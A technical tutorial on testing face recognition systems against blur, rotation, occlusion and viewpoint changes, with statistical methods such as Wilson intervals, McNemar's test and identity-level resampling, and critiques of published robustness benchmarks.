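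The order of the changes also matters. Blurring an image after covering part of it softens the edge of the covered area, which stays sharp if the blur comes first. A sensible order follows the path of the light, with objects in front of the face first, then lens blur, then sensor noise and finally file compression.

### A worked sweep

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator tests a system at a threshold of 0.30, chosen to give an FMR of 0.1% on a separate set of people. The sweep uses 1,000 genuine pairs from 1,000 people and 100,000 impostor pairs. The operator blurs one image in each pair before detection and reports the blur width in pixels at the scale of the aligned crop. The first round uses widths of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The system is acceptable if it rejects no more than 5% of genuine pairs. The rejection rate passes 5% between widths of 2 and 4, so the operator adds widths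 of 2.5, 3 and 3.5.

| Blur width (illustrative) | No face found | Score below 0.30 | FNMR | 95% interval | False matches in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.7–2.1% | 104 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 1.4% | 0.8–2.3% | 101 |
| 2 | 1 | 22 | 2.3% | 1.5–3.4% | 91 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 28 | 3.1% | 2.2–4.4% | 84 |
| 3 | 4 | 52 | 5.6% | 4.3–7.2% | 73 |
| 3.5 | 6 | 86 | 9.2% | 7.6–11.2% | 60 |
| 4 | 9 | 131 | 14.0% | 12.0–16.3% | 48 |
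| 8 | 310 | 596 | 90.6% | 88.6–92.3% | 2 |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent pairs, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 12 failures in 1,000 pairs, the Wilson interval is 0.7% to 2.1%. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p$ plus or minus $z$ standard errors, is unreliable at low error rates. With no failures in 1,000 pairs, it shrinks to zero, as if the system could never fail, while Wilson's upper limit is 0.4%.

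At a width of 4, the FNMR is almost twelve times its starting value, but accuracy, with genuine and impostor pairs counted equally, has fallen by only 6.4% in relative terms. False matches have fallen by more than half, so restoring the original FMR would mean lowering the threshold. Some of the 131 low-scoring pairs would then be accepted again, but the nine pairs with missing faces would stay rejected. At a width of 8, missing faces cause a third of the failures, and a better embedding model could not fix those.

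Failures rise from 12 at blur width 0 to 23 at width 2. The intervals for the two widths overlap, but McNemar's test can still detect an effect of blur because the same 1,000 pairs were tested at both widths and the log records each result. Suppose that 13 pairs went from accepted to rejected and 2 went the other way, a flip rate of 1.5%. If blur had no systematic effect, each of these 15 pairs would be equally likely to flip in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would have a probability of only 0.7%. An ordinary test for two separate groups of 1,000 gives a probability of about 6% for a difference at least as large as that between 12 and 23 failures if blur has no effect. McNemar's test is more sensitive here because it ignores the 985 pairs whose answer did not change. It also works for comparing two models on the same pairs.

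### When people appear more than once

The calculation so far assumes one pair per person. Test sets often have several photographs of each person, and some people are consistently hard to match. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 100 people with five photographs each, which gives ten pairs per person. If two people account for six failures each, the FNMR is still 1.2%, but the evidence is much weaker because the failures come from two people instead of twelve.

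Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend Wilson's formula with a smaller effective number of pairs. For $G$ people it is

$$n^*=\max\left\{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)},\;G\right\}$$

where the tester estimates $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$ by working out a failure rate for each person, taking the variance of these rates and dividing it by $G$. In the example, the 1,000 pairs are worth about 168 independent ones, and the interval widens from 0.7–2.1% to 0.3–4.3%.

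Another method is to resample by identity. A program draws 100 people at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, and calculates the FNMR from all the pairs of each person drawn. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works well when errors are common, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it often gives intervals that are too narrow when errors are rare. In the example, about 13% of the draws include neither of the two difficult people, so the interval runs from 0 to 3.0%. The true rate can't be 0, because the system has already failed in the test.

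Resampling is still convenient for comparing two levels or two models. The program repeatedly draws a sample of people, keeps each person's results together, and calculates the difference in FNMR. Drawing individual pairs instead would treat ten pairs from one person as if they came from ten people.

False match rates need more care, because each photograph usually appears in many impostor pairs. One person with a very common face can cause dozens of false matches. Fogliato and colleagues simulated two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five images each. Methods that ignored or underestimated the dependence between pairs could make one algorithm look worse than the other. Their adjusted version of Wilson's formula did best overall, but some of its intervals were too narrow on real mugshots, possibly because pictures taken on the same day share a camera and lighting.

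Video and repeated alterations raise the same problem. Salih and colleagues tested their gesture recogniser on thousands of frames from 42 held gestures. Counting frames as independent gave an accuracy of 85.0% with an interval of 84.0–86.0%. Counting each held gesture once gave 90.5% with an interval of 77.9–96.2%, about nine times as wide. The wider interval is more accurate because frames from the same held gesture are not independent. Likewise, 20 noisy versions of one photograph are not 20 independent samples.

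### Confirming the failure point

In the worked sweep, 3 is the first width at which the FNMR exceeds 5%. But the operator chose it after seeing the results, and chance may have pushed the count over the limit, since the interval of 4.3–7.2% includes values on both sides of 5%. The more levels and combinations a tester tries, the more often chance will produce such a result. Among 50 harmless settings, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag two or three on average.

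The remedy is to write down the candidate level and the rule for judging it, and then run the frozen system on new people. For their gesture test, Salih and colleagues fixed the main measure, the sample size and the grounds for excluding data before the first flight. They also wrote down a prediction, which was wrong. They acknowledge that they never put the document under version control, so outsiders cannot check when they wrote it. Depositing a dated copy with a third party would make that check possible.

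Suppose that the operator repeats the three middle levels with 2,000 new people, one pair each:

| Blur width (illustrative) | Rejected pairs in 2,000 | FNMR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66 | 3.3% | 2.6–4.2% |
| 3 | 94 | 4.7% | 3.9–5.7% |
| 3.5 | 178 | 8.9% | 7.7–10.2% |

The system passes at 2.5 and fails at 3.5. At 3, the new FNMR is below the limit but the old one was above it, so the operator can either report that the system starts to fail close to 3 or add more pairs.

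## Testing rotation, blur and erasing

Rotation, blur and erasing are the easiest changes to include in a sweep because each takes only a few lines of code. They tend to cause failures at different points. Rotation mostly tests face detection and alignment. Blur removes fine detail that the embedding model uses, and erasing removes whole facial features.

### Rotation before and after alignment

When software rotates an image by an angle $\varphi$, a point at distance $r$ from the centre moves by

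$$d=2r\sin\frac{\varphi}{2}$$

In a typical aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels, the eyes are about 18 pixels from the centre and the corners of the mouth about 39. A 10-degree rotation after alignment moves the eyes by 3 pixels and the mouth by 7. At 30 degrees they move by 9 and 20 pixels, so skin appears where the embedding model's training images had a mouth. The same rotation before alignment can be harmless, but only if the detector finds the face and the landmarks are accurate.

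Older detectors often missed tilted faces. According to *Image based Eye Gaze Tracking and its Applications* (2019), the Viola-Jones detector, which was standard before deep networks, found only upright frontal faces and failed at moderate tilt. *Fast Computation of PERCLOS and Saccadic Ratio* (2015) describes a system whose detector was trained for tilts of up to 15 degrees. If the detector found nothing, the software rotated the image by 30 and 45 degrees in each direction and searched again. If every search tolerates 15 degrees of tilt, the system covers tilts of up to 60 degrees, so a face tilted by 70 degrees would go undetected and get no embedding.

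If a detector repeats its search at several angles that are too far apart, it might miss a face rotated by 20 degrees but find it again at 30. A sweep that rotates images before alignment should therefore use small steps, perhaps 5 degrees up to 60 and 15 degrees from there to 180. It should include 90 and 180 degrees, because phones often save a photograph sideways with a note of the correct orientation, and some software ignores that note.

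*Real-Time Rotation-Invariant Face Detection with Progressive Calibration Networks* (2018) presents a detector designed for faces at any angle. To test it, its developers took 2,845 news photographs containing 5,171 mostly upright faces and rotated the photographs by 90 degrees in each direction and by 180 degrees. This tests whether a detector can handle sideways and upside-down pictures, but not how it performs at 45 degrees. They also collected 370 photographs with 987 faces that were already tilted.

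Recognition can fail even when the face has been found. In a 2018 study, Lu and colleagues found that verification was worse when the two photographs differed by more than 30 degrees of roll, which they attributed to imperfect alignment. Strongly tilted faces may also have been harder for other reasons. Rotating the same photograph in steps rules those reasons out.

For rotation after alignment, angles of 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 degrees in both directions are enough for most purposes. The smaller angles matter most, since an error of a few pixels in locating one eye can tilt a crop by 6 degrees. Adding the angle to the aligner's transform is better than rotating the finished crop, which leaves empty corners that the network may react to and blurs the picture slightly by resampling it a second time.

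### Crops in the wrong place

Misplaced landmarks shift and rescale the face as well as rotating it, so a rotation test should include these errors. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) describes a sweep that tested five recognition systems with combinations of rotation and shift applied to hand-marked eye positions. Performance fell severely when facial features were far from their usual places or outside the crop. At rotations of 10 degrees or more, some systems did best when the face was also shifted, presumably because the shift moved the features partway back. Testing rotation and shift separately would miss this effect.

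Some of the changes moved genuine and impostor scores in the same direction. The pairs remain separable, but they need a different threshold from the one chosen on well-aligned faces.

*Face Shape-Guided Deep Feature Alignment for Face Recognition Robust to Face Misalignment* (2022) used a simpler test on LFW, widening the margin around the detected face before passing the crop to SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, did something similar and measured the loss at a strict setting. They compared all possible pairs in LFW, about 242,000 genuine and 87 million impostor pairs, using crops of three sizes. These are the false non-match rates (FNMR) at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%:

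| Model | 112 × 112 crop | 160 × 160 crop | 250 × 250 crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1.14% | 0.86% | 67.12% |
| AdaFace, trained on WebFace4M | 1.01% | 0.76% | 43.78% |
| AdaFace, trained on WebFace12M | 0.91% | 0.73% | 22.69% |

A slightly looser crop did no harm, but the loosest one made ArcFace reject two thirds of genuine pairs. The photographs were the same in all three tests, so an operator who saw only the last column could easily blame the model for a cropping error. The larger training set halved AdaFace's loss to 23%, which is still far too high for most uses.

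Training partly determines how much a model depends on alignment. *CASIA-Face-Africa* (2021) reports that, on photographs of African subjects, ArcFace models failed almost completely without alignment, while LightCNN models depended on it much less. But in *Stacked Dense U-Nets with Dual Transformers for Robust Face Alignment* (2018), an ArcFace network trained on unaligned faces reached 99.63% on LFW, against 99.78% for one trained with five-point alignment. The main problem therefore seems to be a mismatch between the crops used in training and those used later. Alignment made more difference on the frontal-profile pairs of CFP-FP, where accuracy was 95.43% without alignment, 97.13% with five-point alignment and 98.51% with a 68-point 3D method.

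Network design can also help. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and weighs how much each patch should influence the others, partly by their positions. *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition* (2024) makes this weighting depend on where the facial landmarks are, so that the network can adjust when a face has moved, turned or changed size within the crop. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) uses the method for recognition at long distances. The method still needs landmarks, so it can't help much when their locations are badly wrong.

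### Three kinds of blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Gaussian blur gives a neighbour at horizontal distance $x$ and vertical distance $y$ a weight proportional to

$$e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur. Defocus blur gives equal weight to every pixel within a disc, which is roughly what an out-of-focus lens does. Motion blur averages along a line, whose length and direction are those of the movement during the exposure.

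The widths of the three blurs are not directly comparable. A disc with a radius of 4 pixels spreads light about as much as a Gaussian blur with $\sigma=2$. A line 7 pixels long does too, but only along its own direction, so motion blur needs testing in at least two directions. Vertical motion should blur the eyebrows, eyelids and lips more than horizontal motion does, because they are mostly horizontal lines.

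Adult eyes are about 63 mm apart, so in a crop with the eyes 36 pixels apart, each pixel covers 1.75 mm of the face. This scale helps in choosing realistic blur levels. If a person walks across the view at 1 metre per second and the exposure lasts 1/50 of a second, the face moves 20 mm, or 11 pixels in the crop. At 1/250 of a second, it moves only 2 pixels.

It also shows what disappears. Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$, which leaves the following:

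| Blur width $\sigma$ in the aligned crop | Detail repeating every 7 mm (4 pixels) | Every 14 mm (8 pixels) | Every 28 mm (16 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 29% | 73% | 93% |
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | 29% | 73% |
| 4 pixels | 0% | 0.7% | 29% |

At a blur width of 1 pixel, skin texture is mostly gone, but the eyes and mouth are still clear. At 4 pixels, only coarse shapes remain. Widths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels usually cover the range from no effect to total failure.

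In *FaceMoE*, Narayan and Patel (2026) blurred one photograph in each pair. On LFW, accuracy fell from 99.75% to 99.71% at a blur width of 1 and to 76.53% at a width of 5. On AgeDB-30, whose genuine pairs show the same person 30 years apart, it fell from 97.45% to 97.30% and then to 55.90%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This makes sense because pairs that differ in age start with lower similarity scores, so a smaller drop makes them fail. An operator whose reference photographs are ten years old shouldn't rely on a blur limit measured with recent ones.

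Narayan and Patel also found that their networks responded to skin texture and the details around the eyes, nose and mouth in sharp faces, and to broader shapes in low-resolution faces. Below about 8 by 8 pixels, the face held too little information for reliable matching.

People tolerate strong blur better than current networks do. In a master's thesis at MIT, Nakamura compared the fitted S-shaped curves for five recent models with results from earlier experiments on human recognition. The best models outperformed people at low blur, but people outperformed every model at high blur. Judging by eye whether a blurred photograph is good enough for a system is therefore risky. Because the human results come from separate experiments, the exact point where the curves cross means little.

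Colour had no effect in Nakamura's tests, which is a little surprising, since Verma (2022), in *Transformation Tolerance and Demographic Robustness of Machine-based Face Recognition Systems*, cites earlier studies in which natural colour was important. But Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, also found no significant effect of colour.

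### Early results on image quality

Grm and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests of this kind on deep networks. They trained four designs (AlexNet, VGG-Face, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet) on the same 1.8 million photographs, so differences in training data could not explain the results. They then degraded one photograph in each LFW pair and left the other unchanged. Strong noise, blur, missing pixels and changes in brightness lowered the performance of all four networks, while contrast and compression had little effect.

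The result for compression has held up, but the one for contrast has not. In tests by Kang and colleagues, changing the contrast reduced a MobileNet model's accuracy from 99.40% to 84.07%, while AdaFace lost less than a percentage point. Some of the disagreement may come from stronger settings, since any alteration is harmless if it is mild enough. A claim that a model is robust to contrast changes is therefore of little use without the range of levels tested.

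### Erasing with random blocks

Erasing replaces part of the image with a constant colour or noise. The main parameters are the size, shape, position and fill of the erased area. The patch can cause failures both by hiding features and by adding something the network has rarely seen. Repeating the test with another fill helps to separate these causes. If a black patch causes many more errors than one in the average colour of the face, the failures come partly from what the patch adds.

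Erasing random blocks shows how much loss a system tolerates on average. Levels of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50% of the face are sensible, since a medical mask hides roughly half of it. A block on the forehead hides much less useful information than one of the same size over the eyes, so each pair needs several random positions at each level. The tester should log these positions, because the average can look good even when a system fails nearly every time something covers both eyes.

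A block applied before alignment can also hide the landmarks. A system may then reject someone in sunglasses because the aligner put the eyes in the wrong place, even if the mouth and nose would have been enough for a match. Rerunning the sweep with the original landmarks, as described in the previous section, reveals these alignment errors.

### Finding the regions a decision depends on

A sliding mask shows which areas the similarity score depends on for one pair of images. The tester covers a small square, records the score, moves the square a few pixels and repeats. A 28-pixel square moved in steps of 7 pixels has 169 positions in a 112-pixel crop. Plotting the drop in score at each position gives a map, often called a saliency map.

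Erasing one small region at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose a pair of images scores 0.41 against a match threshold of 0.30, and still scores 0.34 with either eye covered but only 0.18 with both covered. A mask the size of one eye would suggest that the system doesn't need the eyes. Using larger masks, or several at once, avoids that mistake.

Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, use many random masks instead. Their method, CorrRISE, multiplies the picture by a mask containing ten square patches of 30 by 30 pixels, each with a random value between 0 and 1. Together the patches affect about half of the crop. The program repeats this with 500 masks and records a similarity score $s_k$ for each. For every pixel $(i,j)$ it then computes the correlation between the mask's value there, $M_k(i,j)$, and the score:

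$$S(i,j)=\mathrm{corr}_k\big(M_k(i,j),\,s_k\big)$$

A positive value means that the score tends to be higher when the pixel is more visible, so the region around it makes the network rate the two faces as more alike. A negative value marks a region that makes the network rate them as less alike. The program masks only one photograph at a time, because a network may match two unrelated faces if both are masked.

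In ordinary genuine pairs, the maps mostly highlighted the eyes, nose and mouth, though one match depended more on the cheek and another on an open mouth. When the network wrongly matched two strangers, the map showed similar noses and mouths and no clearly dissimilar region. In one failed match with a turned head, the map marked an eye that was visible in the frontal photograph but hidden in the other.

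A map that always highlighted the middle of the face would look convincing without explaining anything. To rule this out, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi replaced the network's parameters with random ones, and the maps became meaningless. They also erased pixels in the order of importance given by each map and measured how quickly accuracy fell. On LFW, the area under this curve was 23.29% for CorrRISE and 29.98% for the next-best method, where lower is better. But the erasing test used only pairs of photos of the same person, so the maps that explain why the network rejects photos of different people have much weaker support.

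With 500 masks, correlations between about -0.09 and 0.09 could easily be chance. A tester who wants to interpret faint regions should use more masks or check whether the map looks the same with a new random set. Each map also applies to only one pair. To claim that a system depends on the eyes in general, the tester would have to cover the eyes in many pairs and measure the FNMR.

### Nineteen models and twenty corruptions

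OODFace, a benchmark by Kang and colleagues, tests all these changes except rotation within the image plane. Its 20 corruptions fall into five groups: lighting and weather, sensor faults, movement, noise and compression, and occlusion. Kang and colleagues prepared versions of LFW, CFP-FP and YouTube Faces, using the middle frame of each YouTube Faces video. The 19 open-source models include eight well-known systems from 2015 to 2024, six network designs trained with the same loss, and five losses applied to the same design.

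These are results for five of the models on LFW. Each figure for a corruption is an average over the five levels:

| Model | Clean | Defocus blur | Motion blur | Random occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.83% | 87.34% | 94.09% | 98.43% |
| TopoFR | 99.78% | 85.53% | 93.56% | 98.10% |
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 88.31% | 95.04% | 94.58% |
| FaceNet | 99.23% | 94.30% | 96.41% | 93.74% |
| SphereFace | 98.20% | 79.71% | 87.67% | 86.13% |

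In the paper's own table, defocus blur raises AdaFace's error rate from 0.17% to 12.66%, and only two of the 20 corruptions raise it more. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the losses from sensor faults, including defocus blur, as negligible for most models. The mistake probably comes from grouping blur with the other two sensor faults, colour shift and pixelation. Those leave AdaFace's accuracy at about 99.8%, so the group average looks much better than the result for blur.

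Averaging over levels also hides how performance declines. AdaFace's 87.34% could come from a steady decline, or from 99.8% at the first three levels and 68.7% at the last two. An operator needs to know which, because a gate with good lenses may only ever produce images within the first three levels.

FaceNet, one of the weaker models on clean LFW, had the highest accuracy of the 19 models under both defocus and motion blur, but AdaFace did much better than FaceNet under occlusion. Larger networks were not always more robust. Among the six network designs, MobileFace had the fewest parameters, 1.2 million, and the highest average accuracy on corrupted images, narrowly ahead of a ResNet50 with 40 million.

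The benchmark also includes changes in appearance, most of them made with generative software. The results for the edits to age and expression are suspiciously similar. AdaFace scored between 96.48% and 96.71% on all six, so closing a person's mouth apparently cost it about as much as ageing them. Make-up, glasses and fringes, which Kang and colleagues added with other methods, cost AdaFace at most half a point. The generator probably altered the person's identity slightly whatever the edit, and much of the loss may come from that. (The generated head turns raise further questions, which the next section covers.)

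Kang and colleagues then looked for remedies. Defences developed against deliberate attacks on networks brought little improvement. Software that restores damaged images helped with noise, especially for the weaker models, but worsened results for some other corruptions. They also tested general vision-language models on comparing faces, and GPT-4o mini answered 98.98% correctly. The four accuracies they report would all fit a test of only 98 samples, in which GPT-4o mini would have made one error. Its true error rate could then be as high as 5.6%, above AdaFace's average of 4.8%.

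### Counting the rejected photographs

With the three commercial services, the ranking depends on how the tester treats photographs in which the service finds no face. These are the results under random occlusion:

| Service | No face found | Accuracy on accepted samples | Accuracy with rejections counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 40.36% | 98.77% | 58.91% |
| Aliyun | 39.91% | 97.86% | 58.81% |
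| iFLYTEK | 29.54% | 86.87% | 61.21% |

Tencent's service ranks best and iFLYTEK's worst when rejections are excluded, but iFLYTEK's ranks first when they count as errors. A service can raise its accuracy on accepted samples by rejecting the difficult ones.

Counting every rejection as an error is a little too harsh for verification, because a gate that finds no face in an impostor's photo still correctly keeps the impostor out. If the rejections fell equally on genuine and impostor pairs, and each counted as "different people", Tencent's accuracy would be about 79%. That figure doesn't show the main problem, which is that the service would turn away about 40% of genuine users before comparing any faces. Reporting the FNMR and FMR separately would show this.

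Rejections can also distort averages. Aliyun's service found no face in any of the images with salt-and-pepper noise, so there were no accepted samples on which to measure accuracy, but the table lists that accuracy as 0%. The published average of 94.47% includes this zero and the result for clean images. The average over the other 19 corruptions alone is 99.17%.

### When degraded strangers match

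When one photograph is sharp and the other is strongly blurred, a system rejects nearly everyone, but it may match strangers when both are badly blurred.

Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, found the reason in the embeddings. They damaged 1,000 of 10,000 face images with blur, low resolution, rotation or occlusion, then clustered all the embeddings by similarity. The unrecognizable faces formed one cluster, more than a hundred times the size of any other. It contained both blurred and covered faces, so similar appearance alone doesn't explain the grouping. Naturally poor images from WIDER FACE, a dataset for testing face detectors, also clustered together. The network had been trained almost entirely on recognizable faces, and explanations for why it groups the unrecognizable ones together are still conjecture.

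A simple calculation shows how this leads to false matches. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the cosines between two embeddings and the centre of the cluster, and let $\rho$ be the angle between what remains of the embeddings once one removes the part that points towards the centre. Their similarity score is

$$c_1c_2+\sqrt{1-c_1^2}\,\sqrt{1-c_2^2}\,\cos\rho$$

Suppose that blur has moved the images of two strangers to a cosine of 0.6 with a common direction, and that the images have nothing else in common, so that $\cos\rho=0$. They score 0.36 against each other and pass a threshold of 0.30. A sharp photograph with a cosine of 0.05 to that direction would score only 0.03 against either of them. It would also score poorly against a blurred picture of the same person if the blur had removed most of what the two pictures had in common.

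Results from Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *TransFIRA+*, suggest how far strangers move closer. They blurred images from IJB-C and measured the average cosine between each ArcFace embedding and the centre of the right person's embeddings, as well as its lead over the nearest wrong person. Subtracting the lead gives the last column:

| Gaussian blur | Cosine to the right person | Lead over the nearest wrong person | Cosine to the nearest wrong person |
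|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.634 | 0.335 | 0.298 |
| Light | 0.634 | 0.334 | 0.299 |
| Moderate | 0.604 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Heavy | 0.487 | 0.083 | 0.403 |

Heavy blur removes three quarters of the lead. About two fifths of that loss comes from the nearest wrong person getting closer, and the rest from the right person getting farther away. (This assumes that the centres are the same at every blur level.)

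Lu and colleagues found such false matches in 2018, when some pairs of very blurred images showing different people against similar backgrounds received high scores. They reduced the score whenever the face detector had low confidence in either image. For one network, multiplying these scores by 0.80 instead of 0.95 raised the share of genuine pairs accepted from 41.0% to 47.2%, at a false match rate of one in 100,000.

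Deng, Xiong and colleagues use the distance from the cluster instead. If either image is too close to the cluster's centre, the system returns "unsure". In their test on IJB-C, they counted every "unsure" as "different people", and the error rate still fell by 58% at an FMR of one in 100,000. Degraded photographs of strangers had produced many of the highest impostor scores. Removing those scores allows a lower threshold at the same FMR, so more genuine pairs with clear photographs pass. People whose photographs are poor do not benefit, so a tester should report how often the system returns "unsure".

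A sweep that degrades only one image per pair suits a passport gate, but it will usually miss this kind of false match. Testing a system that compares two surveillance images requires impostor pairs in which both images are degraded, including pairs with different kinds of damage, such as one blurred face and one covered face.

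## Varying viewpoint in a test

Software can blur or rotate any photograph, but a side view includes parts of the head that a frontal photograph doesn't show. A tester can ignore those parts and warp the flat picture, photograph people from several directions at once, render 3D models of heads, or use a generative network to fill in the missing parts.

| Method | What stays fixed | Main cost | How it can mislead |
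|---|---|---|---|
| Planar warp | The visible surface of the face | Almost none | A model can pass and still fail on real head turns |
| Several cameras | The person, the expression and the moment | A studio and volunteers | Few people, and no data between the camera angles |
| Rendered 3D heads | Everything except the angle | 3D scans or a face model | The faces differ from real photographs |
| Generated views | The look of a real photograph | Computing time and extra control tests | The software may change the person's identity |

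### Planar warps

Many image libraries include a random perspective function, which moves the four corners of a picture by random amounts and stretches the rest to fit. The formula behind it is a homography, which sends each point $(x,y)$ to

$$x'=\frac{h_1x+h_2y+h_3}{h_7x+h_8y+1},\qquad y'=\frac{h_4x+h_5y+h_6}{h_7x+h_8y+1}$$

Each corner gives two equations, so four corners determine the eight parameters. If $h_7$ and $h_8$ are zero, the transform is affine. Otherwise, one side of the picture becomes larger than the other.

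A homography exactly reproduces the effect of tilting a flat photograph in front of the camera. It also reproduces the effect of turning a camera about its own centre. The same rays of light still reach the camera, so no part of the scene appears or disappears, and depth doesn't matter. Homographies therefore suit tests of passport photographs scanned at an angle, or of faces near the edge of the frame. In a wide-angle picture, a face 30 degrees from the centre looks about 15% too long in the direction away from the centre.

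Planar warps don't suit tests of head turns, because a homography keeps straight lines straight. In a frontal photograph, the bridge of the nose, its tip and the middle of the mouth lie on one line, and they stay on one line after any planar warp. When a real head turns by 45 degrees, a nose tip 3 cm in front of the eyes moves 2.1 cm off that line, a third of the distance between the eyes. The ears, which lie behind the eyes, shift the other way. A planar warp can't reproduce these shifts, nor can it hide the far cheek and reveal the area around the near ear, as a real turn does.

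Alignment can also undo the warp's shift, scale and rotation, which account for four of its eight parameters. A model may therefore pass the test because little of the change reached it.

The strength setting of a random perspective function is usually a fraction of the picture's size, which doesn't correspond to a fixed angle. A tester who wants reproducible levels can simulate a card tilted by an angle $\theta$ at a distance $d$ from the camera:

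$$x'=\frac{d\,x\cos\theta}{d+x\sin\theta},\qquad y'=\frac{d\,y}{d+x\sin\theta}$$

If a print 20 cm wide tilts by 30 degrees at a distance of 40 cm, its near edge looks 29% taller than its far edge.

### Photographs from several cameras

Photographs from a ring of cameras, like those in Multi-PIE, show real heads from known angles, but the angles are fixed when the studio is built. Light CNN's accuracy on Multi-PIE dropped sharply between 45 and 60 degrees, and the photographs can't show where in that range the steep drop begins. Multi-PIE also has only 337 people. With one genuine pair per person, a model that makes no errors could still have a true false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.9%. Comparing each frontal photograph with everyone else's 60-degree view gives about 113,000 impostor pairs, far too few to set a threshold for one false match in a million, so the threshold has to come from another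 collection.

Differences between cameras can look like effects of pose. If the camera at 75 degrees is slightly out of focus, the model will seem to fail at 75 degrees. To check for this, the tester can ask a few people to face each camera in turn and compare the frontal scores. A ring of cameras also changes the angle without changing the shadows on the face. Someone who turns away from a bright window changes both the angle and the lighting, so the test may understate how much accuracy drops when people turn their heads.

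A cheaper setup uses one camera and marks on the wall for people to look at. Many people turn their eyes further than their heads, so the tester should measure the head's angle in each photograph instead of relying on the mark's position.

### Rendered heads

Most rendered tests use a 3D morphable model, a statistical model built from scans of real heads. A few dozen numbers control the shape of the head and others control the skin, so choosing these numbers at random produces a new person. The software can then render that person from any angle and distance, under any lighting.

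In *PoseBias*, Choithwani, Almeida and Egger placed 117 virtual cameras around rendered heads, at 13 yaws up to 60 degrees either way and 9 pitches up to 40 degrees. For each camera, they rendered 1,000 people with varied expressions and lighting, trained a separate network to identify them, and tested it on new images from the same camera. At zero pitch, accuracy was 85.5% for the frontal camera and about 40% for the cameras 60 degrees to either side.

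This experiment measured how hard it is to tell people apart from a given view, even for a network that specialises in that view. It did not measure how well a fixed model matches a portrait to a turned face. But it does bear on the cause of such failures. When Choithwani and colleagues trained one network equally on all angles, its accuracy still depended strongly on the camera position. More profile images in training may therefore not close the whole gap. (Their network had first learned from real, mostly frontal photographs, which could explain part of the result.)

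They also suggest that the best view is slightly off-centre, but their results are too noisy to show it. Five repeats of the frontal experiment had a mean of 88.96% and a standard deviation of 3.72 points. At one pitch, the cameras 40 degrees to either side scored 88.5% and 60.2%, although heads are nearly symmetrical. The angles within each camera's images also had a spread of 20 degrees, while neighbouring cameras were only 10 degrees apart. A sweep for verification should use exact angles and the same people at every angle.

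Some testers start from a real photograph instead of a random face. A photograph contains little depth information, so the software has to wrap it around a 3D head that fits only roughly. Banerjee and colleagues, who found that match rates fall with yaw when the head shape changes, also compared faces with renderings of the same faces. The average similarity was only about 0.60, even though the renderings used the original skin texture. Close-fitting heads did no better than looser ones, but all the heads came from the same sex and ethnic group as the face, so the experiment did not include very bad fits.

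Changing the head shape hurt recognition of Asian faces more than white ones. Banerjee and colleagues think this may be because their collection of 3D heads had far fewer Asian ones. A rendered test could therefore make a recognition model look biased when the problem is a shortage of suitable 3D heads.

Rendering both images of a pair from one complete head avoids the mismatch between profile and front. But the two images then share a rendering style, which may raise the scores of both genuine and impostor pairs. The tester should include rendered impostor pairs and check their false match rate (FMR) at the threshold chosen on real photographs.

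Testing on rendered faces can also change how models rank. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six networks with 864 people's judgements of how similar two faces look. On random pairs of rendered faces in varied poses, a network trained to identify people in real photographs agreed with the human judgements significantly less than four of the other five networks did. On photorealistic faces, it agreed with the human judgements more than all five did. The study measured agreement with people rather than verification accuracy, and the two sets of faces differed in more than realism. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to choose between models on rendered faces alone.

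### Searching instead of stepping through a grid

A grid works well for yaw and pitch, but not for the dozens of numbers that define a rendered face. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) uses a search program instead.

The program starts with a guess at the settings and draws new settings at random near it. It renders two images of the resulting person and computes their similarity score. Then it moves the guess towards settings that gave low scores, and repeats. A run ends when a pair's score falls below the threshold or after 200 iterations. In the main experiment, the program controlled 30 numbers for head shape, 30 for skin, yaw up to 90 degrees either way and pitch up to 22.5 degrees.

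Ruiz and colleagues compared this search with two kinds of random sampling. One drew every value within the limits with equal probability, and the other drew from a wide bell curve:

| Network | Failures in 1,000 pairs, equal probability | Failures in 1,000 pairs, bell curve | Search runs that found a failure, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 7 | 51 |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 4 | 43 |
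| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 2 | 23 | 66 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0 | 2 | 42 |

The paper presents these results as accuracies, which for the first network are 49% under the search and 99.9% under uniform random sampling. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 49% is a share of runs with up to 200 attempts each, while the 99.9% is a share of single attempts.

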